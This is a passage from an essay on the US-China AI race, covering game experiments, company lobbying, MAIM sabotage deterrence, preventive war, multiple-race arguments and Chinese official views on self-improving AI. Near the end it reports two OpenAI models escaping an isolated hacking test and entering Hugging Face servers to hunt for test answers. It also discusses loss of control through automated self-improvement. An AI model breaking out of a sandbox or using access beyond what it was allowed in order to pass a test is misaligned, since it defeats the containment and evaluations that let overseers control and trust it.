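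The results supported neither of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. People in the 90% group were no more careful than people in the 60% group, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. Among players who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

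The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but only after rounds in which both had played safe, and this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment also left out a central feature of the AI race, because a setback hurt only the winner, while a disaster on one side of the AI race could ruin both. The copying result does fit the stag hunt, where each side rushes because it expects the other to.

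AI models are a poor substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game, in which up to five companies race. Models that could recite the rules still lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated payoffs, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. The models did not share a strategy. A simulated race between AI players may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than what governments would do.

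### Companies that cite China

American technology companies have used fear of losing to China to argue against regulation since before the current AI boom. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces the practice to 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

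In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz also launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they say help China.

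OpenAI has also used competition with China to argue for government money and looser copyright restrictions. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on Trump's AI action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

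Transformer's article summarizes a paper that its writer co-wrote, and it discloses that the publication's main funder also paid for think tanks that helped shape Biden's China policy. But the quotations and campaigns it collects are public, and together they show that companies profit from making a Chinese victory look as bad as possible. This matters because, in the worked example, the low value given to losing makes haste rational. The evidence doesn't show that the companies are wrong about China, or even insincere.

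Some people in China make this argument too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the action plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### If only one side slows down

Supporters of the race reply that all this recommends mutual restraint, and that restraint by one side alone just hands over the lead. When prominent AI scientists and others called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. The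 exchange appears in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

The worked example supports this reply when a country sees losing as disastrous. At *v* = 0, a country that takes care while its rival hurries gets 0.140, the worst result in the table. Its care cuts the world's risk of disaster by a quarter, but most of the benefit goes to a rival it fears as much as the disaster.

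Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the forum post, thinks AI is worse than nuclear weapons in this respect. A country can deter an attack by building nuclear weapons, without firing them. But Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that has held back can't retaliate. He concludes that stopping makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. By the post's arithmetic, that figure is right only for someone who thinks extinction is about as bad as winning is good. His point about retaliation is harder to answer, because each side would have to discover cheating before the other finishes.

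Roussel and colleagues model what a country loses by pausing alone. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe, after which it can still win. In a winner-take-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. If it pauses while its rival races, its chance falls to about 67%. The researchers' formulas imply that pausing is still the leader's best choice if it considers losing control about as bad as winning is good. The follower, which more than triples its chance of winning by racing, would pause only if it considered losing control nearly four times as bad as winning is good. Between those two values, only the leader pauses.

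If two countries are level, pausing alone makes sense for either one only if it considers losing control of the AI about nine times as bad as winning is good. A country with a long lead can therefore realistically consider pausing alone, but a country without one would give up a great deal by doing so. Even a country with a long lead would raise its rival's chance of winning by pausing, and the rival's system would have been built in haste.

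Graylin rejects the premise that China would keep racing even if the United States slowed down. He notes that China regulates its AI industry more heavily than most countries, spends a fraction of what American companies spend on data centers, and makes its companies get approval before buying the Nvidia chips that Washington has agreed to sell them. These facts suggest that Beijing isn't putting speed above everything else, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an American slowdown. Rules for public chatbots needn't slow research inside a company, and limits on foreign chips may be meant to help Chinese chipmakers.

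## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman think China might attack an American superintelligence project, and count this as a reason not to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the same threat could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

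The argument starts with a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it may dominate every other country, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The government can't accept either outcome, so it will disable the project before the rival finishes. The rival can foresee this, so it doesn't try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

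MAIM is the deterrence part of a broader strategy that also includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and both superpowers have reason to want this. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces. Countries would still compete in AI under this strategy, and the threat of sabotage would apply only to a bid for dominance.

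The clearest example of such a bid is full recursive self-improvement, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a country could use it to go quickly from a small lead to superintelligence. It is also a likely way to lose control of the AI, because people would oversee so little of the work.

The paper predicts that governments will sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. To make this less dangerous, it recommends that governments tell each other what they won't tolerate, agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, and build data centers away from cities. It also recommends that they avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival panics. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's recommendation that American labs shut out Chinese spies as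 soon as possible.

### Recognizing the threshold in time

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening harmful consequences. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against a checklist of conditions from military deterrence. Both sides must be able to recognize a threshold, and the threatening government must notice in time that its rival has crossed it. That government must also be able to stop the project, and the rival must believe that it will. Finally, an attack must not grow into a wider war, which could do more harm than the project itself.

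Hendrycks has suggested a threshold of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. But each new model automates a little more of the research, so a country could reach full automation through steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. A model trained to program better will probably also do better AI research, whatever its developer intended.

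Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive, yet no country has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout would be obvious, while the handover of research from people to machines might not be, even inside the company where it happens.

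Automated AI research would be hard to detect from abroad, because the same data center can serve customers and run the research. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a final push to superintelligence, or might count the chips correctly and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, although the company was already known. Fear of sabotage would give each country another reason to hide its progress.

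The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have. Abecassis thinks self-improvement might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. A rival would have some time if self-improvement required several training runs that each took months, but it might have very little if developers found ways to get much more out of models they had already trained.

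Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary spying and move to agreed checks later. That is a plausible way out, but it means deterrence would be least reliable in its early years.

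### Stopping the project without starting a war

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to disrupt because they depend on fragile supply chains, companies with lax security, and enormous data centers that are hard to hide. Michael Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at RAND, disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

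Sabotage might therefore delay a project without ending it. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both projects continued more slowly. He hadn't yet seen a scenario in which sabotage, or even open attack, halted development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and such exercises partly reflect what their designers and players already believe.

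A delay could still matter a great deal to the country that is behind. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written for a general audience, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025. A six-month delay to American work would erase a lead of that size if China's own work continued.

It is less clear whether the prospect of a delay would *deter* anyone. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller point out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race, because the country would have to spend money on protection and might choose a less threatening method than full automation. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM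 as a way to slow the race, but the original paper promised that no power would dare to try.

The threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders would have to weigh that risk before attacking an American project, and they might decide to risk American dominance instead. Governments also treat training AI as normal business and bombing data centers as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

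There are signs of such a change in Washington. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, has proposed that the United States prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI. The proposal isn't US policy, but it may still worry Beijing.

The ladder of responses is supposed to keep a confrontation under control. A government would begin with mild, covert interference to show that it is serious and give its rival a chance to back down. The rival could also use that chance to protect the project or retaliate. If mild measures only delay the project, the government must threaten something worse, perhaps against targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis describes this as a move from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which makes the country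 suffer for attempting it. Punishment carries a much higher risk of war.

Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's research for signs of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. A frightened government would indeed have a motive to attack with or without their doctrine, but their proposals also affect how likely an attack is. Clear warnings could prevent a misunderstanding, but a policy of leaving data centers exposed makes an attack more tempting if a misunderstanding occurs.

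Oscar Delaney later broke the argument into three claims, in Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, and gave his own odds for each, assuming the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
- China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

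Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the standoff works as predicted. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely to hold even when each step it relies on is likely. Delaney's estimate also doesn't measure whether governments should want the standoff, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help with safety, and how one feels about a future shared with China.

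### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What is under threat | The attacker's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear launch | A judgment that the rival is near dominance |
| Who moves first | The aggressor, and the victim then retaliates | The threatening country, before its rival finishes |
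| What survives an attack | Enough weapons to retaliate | Researchers, their findings and perhaps copies of the model |
| What keeps the peace | Neither side can win by striking first | Each side can disable the other's project |

Wildeford and Delaney compare AI deterrence with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker on nearly every point, including whether a victim could identify its attacker and still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that those two objections don't apply, because MAIM works by preemption rather than retaliation, and a secret saboteur can stop a project as well as a known one. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Unlike the United States and China, however, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

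Their reply also concedes Mazarr's main point. The Cold War standoff was stable because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by hurrying, whereas MAIM is stable only while each side can succeed by attacking first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear side of this as a formula. Let *V* be the value of disarming a rival, *π* the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* a fixed cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if

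*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If we leave out *I*, a strike with a 50% chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth more than the damage from failure. With a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than nine times the damage. The reason to wait is stronger when the retaliation would be worse.

In the paper's model of a race to AGI, however, even a very high *D* gives a country no reason to hold back, because waiting makes it no safer when its rival may cause the same disaster. This assumption is bleaker than the one in the worked example above, where one country's care reduced the danger to both. The threat of sabotage is an attempt to restore a reason to hold back, though losing a project is a far smaller loss than losing a country's cities.

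### The temptation to strike early

MAIM assumes that an attack, or the fear of one, restores the balance. A country that expects to lose the race might instead start a war while it still can. Political scientists call this a preventive attack because it responds to a future loss of power, unlike a preemptive attack, which responds to a threat that seems imminent.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how such a war could start. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer from being dominated at 100 and from attacking, including retaliation, at 30. An attack would halve the chance of domination. Attacking is then worthwhile if the government thinks the chance without an attack is above 60%, since half of 60% of 100 is 30. A revised intelligence estimate that raised the chance from 50% to 70% could be enough to start a war, even if the estimate was wrong.

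Fear of being attacked adds to the pressure. Arnold describes a spiral in which each country expects its rival to strike if the rival suspects a breakthrough, and so decides it should strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. The country leading in AI could also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

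China might move against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the most sophisticated chips, instead of American data centers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks this would be China's most obvious move. He suggests that instead of invading or blockading the island, Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on its imports and challenge Washington to resist. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. A plan that covers only attacks on AI projects would not address this danger.

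Ferguson compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, a period that Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on. During those years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favored threatening the Soviet Union with war, and in the 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program. The United States attacked neither country. These precedents show that serious people consider preventive war, but that governments have strong reasons to reject it. Mazarr adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts don't currently think a decisive defeat is approaching.

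Mazarr would reduce the temptation to attack by making attacks less effective. In the calculation above, if data centers were protected and dispersed so that an attack removed only a quarter of the danger, attacking would never be worthwhile, however frightened the government was. He also wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up in AI and prepares its society for AI-related disasters. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend resilience over trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

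This approach works best if superintelligence arrives through many small steps, as Mazarr expects. If research suddenly accelerated, a protected data center would also protect the project its rivals most feared. Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, when countries make advanced chips or concentrate them in large data centers. Governments can observe those activities more easily than a change in who is doing the research. But countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI long before anyone could prove that the danger was real.

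## The case that there is no single race to win

Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the contest does not have one finish line and one victor. He disagrees with most supporters and critics of the race, who see superintelligence as the prize. In his view, the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, and an edge in one "does not automatically translate into an advantage in the others". He thinks the most likely outcome is that each country leads in some of them, which he calls "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

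Kahl still thinks AI is important, and he worries that the United States could build the best models and still lose ground to China. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, gives 5G mobile networks as a precedent. American companies invested heavily in 5G and built large networks, but security officials despaired because the country still relied on hardware made elsewhere.

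### Who leads in what

Kahl and Mitre count five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Four are races to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly running "several different AI races" of their own. He named efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines, along with a drive to make chips without foreign help.

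Together, their accounts give a mixed scoreboard:

| Contest | Who leads | Reasons they give |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States | The best Chinese models are months behind |
| Chips and compute | United States | American companies have better chips, more of them and more money |
| Cost and efficiency | No leader named | Chinese labs put more effort into it because they are short of chips, but American labs work on it too |
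| Adoption by developers | China in downloads, the United States in revenue | Most top Chinese models are free to download, while most top American ones are paid services |
| Robots and factories | China in production, the United States in robot software and self-driving cars | China has the larger manufacturing base and supply chain |
| Markets in poorer countries | China is gaining | American companies go where customers can pay, while Beijing subsidizes construction |
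| Military and intelligence use | China has a structural advantage | The Chinese state requires civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces |

A country can gain ground by offering cheaper models, even if they aren't the best. Chinese labs often make their models cheaper to run by using only some of the parameters for each piece of text and by storing the parameters as less precise numbers. Edelman told Brookings that some American companies privately admit they are uneasy about Chinese open-weight models but use them anyway because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Kyle Chan.

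But downloads are a weak measure of power. They bring the developer little money, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers can keep running it whatever Beijing does. Kahl is more concerned about influence over what people read. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), an interview with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, he describes an exercise in which his Stanford students write memos on a crisis in the South China Sea, then ask an American model and a Chinese one how China would respond. The two models give very different answers.

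Kahl thinks manufacturing is the contest China is most likely to win decisively. A country that invents a drug or a missile still has to make it. He told Chivvis that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States. The gap partly reflects the size of China's manufacturing sector, and many industrial robots just repeat fixed movements. But if leads compound, a lead in robotics might compound too. Kyle Chan explained to Brookings that robots in factories collect data, which companies use to train better robots, which then go into more factories.

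Kahl and Mitre still want strict export controls. Kahl thinks selling H200 chips to China makes a divided outcome more likely, because it helps Chinese companies spread cheap AI abroad and build it into machines. Kyle Chan would keep the controls but put most of Washington's effort into strengthening AI at home. He also concedes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered.

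### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who criticized Anthropic's 2028 scenarios, makes the historical argument. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and combine well with other inventions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues discuss the book at length in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025).

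Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy faster than their rivals, rather than by dominating the most important new industries, as the leading-sector theory holds. Spreading the technology takes decades because a country needs not only a few brilliant inventors but also schools and training systems that turn out large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each industry. Productivity then grows across the economy, and national power grows with it.

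Ding tests the two theories against the case of Japan. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and led innovation in other key industries. If leading sectors decided national power, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't. Computers spread more quickly and widely through the American economy, which Ding attributes to the United States having trained more people in software engineering. The benefits took time to appear. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom didn't come until the 1990s.

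Japan's case counts against the leading-sector theory, but it is weaker evidence for Ding's own theory. Japan had only about half as many people as the United States, so it might have failed to overtake it even if it had used computers just as well. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up but that China is likely to. Ding has other evidence, including a statistical comparison of many countries and the case of Germany. German chemists led the world in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by applying basic chemical processes across many industries.

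Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, finds the theory persuasive about the past but hard to use. It doesn't help a government predict which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. If the lag is as long as Ding thinks, the balance of power begins to shift decades before anyone can see it, further ahead than politicians plan.

A country with worse AI could gain more from it by using it more widely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American AI raises output by 50% wherever companies use it, but they use it in only 10% of the economy. The national gain is 5%. If Chinese AI raises output by only 40% but companies use it in 30% of the economy, China gains 12%. At those rates of adoption, American AI would have to raise output by more than 120% where companies use it for the United States to gain more than China.

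Even people who agree that adoption matters most dispute how fast each country is adopting AI. Ding judged the United States better placed to spread AI because it has more computer scientists and AI specialists working throughout its economy. Kahl, looking at factories, expects China to do better. Both could be right if AI spreads faster through offices in the United States and faster through factories in China.

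### Why better models may change little at first

Ding's evidence comes from older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI that keeps improving quickly. They consider AI transformative, but expect the speed at which people and organizations change to limit how fast society changes.

Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. They don't treat these delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask how testing could become faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention.

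Their argument isn't about China, but it matters for the race. If hospitals, factories and armies take years to make use of a new model, a rival six months behind can have an equally good one before the leader has gained much from its own. The countries would then be competing mainly to change their institutions, and better models alone wouldn't win that contest.

This reasoning is weakest where AI can act without waiting for anyone to build or approve something. Cyberattacks are one example, since an attacker can use a new model as soon as it works. Kyle Chan, who dislikes talk of a race, told Brookings that the United States should keep its lead in cyber capabilities. He thinks the country would be in a bad position if China got a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos first and could test it on American defenses. AI research is another example, since developers can use a better model in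 their work almost at once.

### If AI could improve itself without people

The main objection to the idea that there are several races is that full recursive self-improvement would make the frontier race matter more than all the others. A country with superintelligence could use it to design cheaper models, better robots and the factories to build them. If the United States got there first, China's strengths in those areas would matter little, because the United States could overtake it in each.

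Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related doubt about Ding's theory in their review for Drezner and colleagues, asking whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and its self-replication could drive its own spread. In Ding's history, a technology spreads only as fast as a country can train engineers. If an AI can do an engineer's work, a country with enough chips can run more copies of it instead of training more people. In the calculation above, self-improvement could help the United States by pushing the gain from each use past 120% and by raising the share of the economy that uses AI.

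One reply is that self-improvement won't lead to runaway progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended research. When they had AI agents attempt such research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence about the agents they tested, but models are improving so quickly that the result may not hold for long.

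Edelman told Brookings that AGI has no clear finish line and that nobody will be notified when it arrives. This is a fair criticism of the word "race" but a poor answer to the objection, because a lead can become overwhelming gradually, without a single moment of victory.

Dan Wang, a writer on China quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is skeptical only of a decisive strategic advantage. He prefers to talk about "winning the AI future", which includes building good models and spreading them through society. He wants the United States to build more power stations and revive its manufacturing, because China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck. His argument holds if Chinese labs stay close enough to have good models of their own by then.

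Kahl's point about manufacturing also depends on how soon China develops a comparable AI. Suppose an American superintelligence needed five years to build enough factories to match China's. If China had a comparable AI within one year, its existing factories would give it a large advantage for the other four. If China needed ten years, its factories would only delay American dominance.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay republished by Kritik Bakis, identifies the questions behind this dispute: whether AI is heading toward superintelligence, how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The objection holds only if superintelligence is reachable and copying becomes slow or difficult. China's intentions matter less, because a country that never tried to reach the frontier could still be dominated by one that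 did.

### What would prove either side wrong

The case for separate contests would weaken if a lead in models began to produce leads elsewhere. For example, American companies might use AI to design and build robot factories so quickly that the United States closed the gap in production. The case would also weaken if the time between a model's release and its wide use in physical industries fell from years to weeks, or if AI took over more of the research and the gap between American and Chinese models grew with each release.

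The case for a single decisive race would be weaker if AI did nearly all the research at a leading American company for a year or two and Chinese labs still stayed only months behind. It would also be weaker if one country clearly had the best models for several years but gained no more than its rival in productivity, exports or military strength.

Both sides can explain away a few years without such evidence. Ding expects long delays before a technology changes national power, and people who believe in an intelligence explosion can say it hasn't started yet. Tests of AI's ability to do research could resolve part of the dispute sooner. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended research tests regularly with better models. If agents began to pass, one of the main reasons for doubting full self-improvement would disappear, although clinical trials and factories would take as long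 as before.

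## How Chinese leaders, companies and researchers see self-improving AI

American arguments for hurrying usually assume that China is hurrying too. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the same argument: the United States must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He says people in the AI industry who defend American strategy to him often begin by admitting that they aren't experts on China.

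Whether China is racing to build self-improving AI depends on which people in China one means. The Communist Party and the government mostly want AI used in factories, laboratories and offices, though they have begun to mention AGI. Several company leaders now say openly they want models that improve themselves. Many leading scientists want this too, but they expect it to happen slowly and to involve robots.

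### What the state has put in writing

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets national priorities until 2030. One of its many goals is to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation Zilan Qian uses in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading when Beijing used the term in 2017 but is harder to defend now, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately.

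Still, "explore" is a weak verb, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Beijing puts far more effort into "AI+", its program for using AI in manufacturing, science and other fields. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI+ is China's biggest AI policy of recent years and that Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks Americans, unlike China's leaders, fit each new result into a story about whether AGI is close.

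But Sheehan says they now care about AI more than any other technology. Di's *China's AI Strategy*, an essay translated by Sinification, calls AI's disruption at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Yu Xiaohui, who runs a state research institute for information technology, noted in May 2026 that Xi had twice chaired Politburo study sessions on AI and called its development a strategic question. Yu's article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier of AI and the competitive landscape"), appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal.

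In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Party leaders, at one of its study sessions. By Qian's account, Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. Three months later, at China's main AI conference, Zheng described a system that takes a broad goal, breaks it into tasks, carries them out and uses the results to refine its own behavior. Qian considers the briefing the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists influencing the leadership. The briefing shows that the leaders listened to someone with these views, but not that they adopted them, or even that he raised self-improvement with them.

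Party theorists tend to describe AI as a tool. In June 2026 the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* published an essay by Yang Jianlei as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"). Yang argues that people want AI to extend human abilities, as earlier tools of production did, rather than to be a separate kind of mind. He admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips and tends to improve on ideas that began in the West. He proposes that China stop copying the Western approach of piling up computing power and instead use its strengths in electricity, manufacturing and places to try AI out.

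In July, Wen (2026) made a similar point in a *Qiushi* commentary titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"). Anyone who holds this view would see an AI that designs its successors without people more as a policy failure than as a policy goal.

### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

A few days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, *Qiushi* published a much starker warning that, in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collected reactions that differ on how much the article matters.

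Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, so readers can also take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase *zhineng baofa* as a looser "intelligence burst", which needn't involve AI that redesigns itself, so the English version may make the article sound closer to I. J. Good's idea than it is.

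The warning also had precedents. In January 2026, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), interviewed Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He doubted that human feedback, today's main method of teaching models human values, would work on superintelligence. He called for an international body with real power to coordinate AI governance, and said he would rather go a little slower and get safety right than rush into catastrophe. The next month, the English-language state newspaper China Daily ran excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

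In July, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated hacking test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They had inferred that the site might hold materials for the test. In an article on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong wrote that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction, but argued that the answer was to keep developing AI while governing it faster. Zhong also blamed the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety.

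Five days earlier, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the fine horse of AI run both fast and steadily"), a commentary on the same website, had explained Xi's wish that AI should run like a fine horse. The commentator wrote that stability without speed is stagnation, and that speed without stability is reckless. The risks discussed were ordinary ones, such as biased algorithms and misuse of data.

The journal's November article seems to express an existing concern more strongly, this time in the journal itself. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. The November article is therefore weak evidence of a new policy. It also doesn't show whether China is racing, because people who fear self-improving AI, such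 as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, may still want to build it first.

### What the companies want

Company leaders have been more direct than the state. In October 2025, NBC News reported that Alibaba had publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence. According to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), this challenged the common belief that China cares only about practical uses. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow reported that she said there was already a practical path to it.

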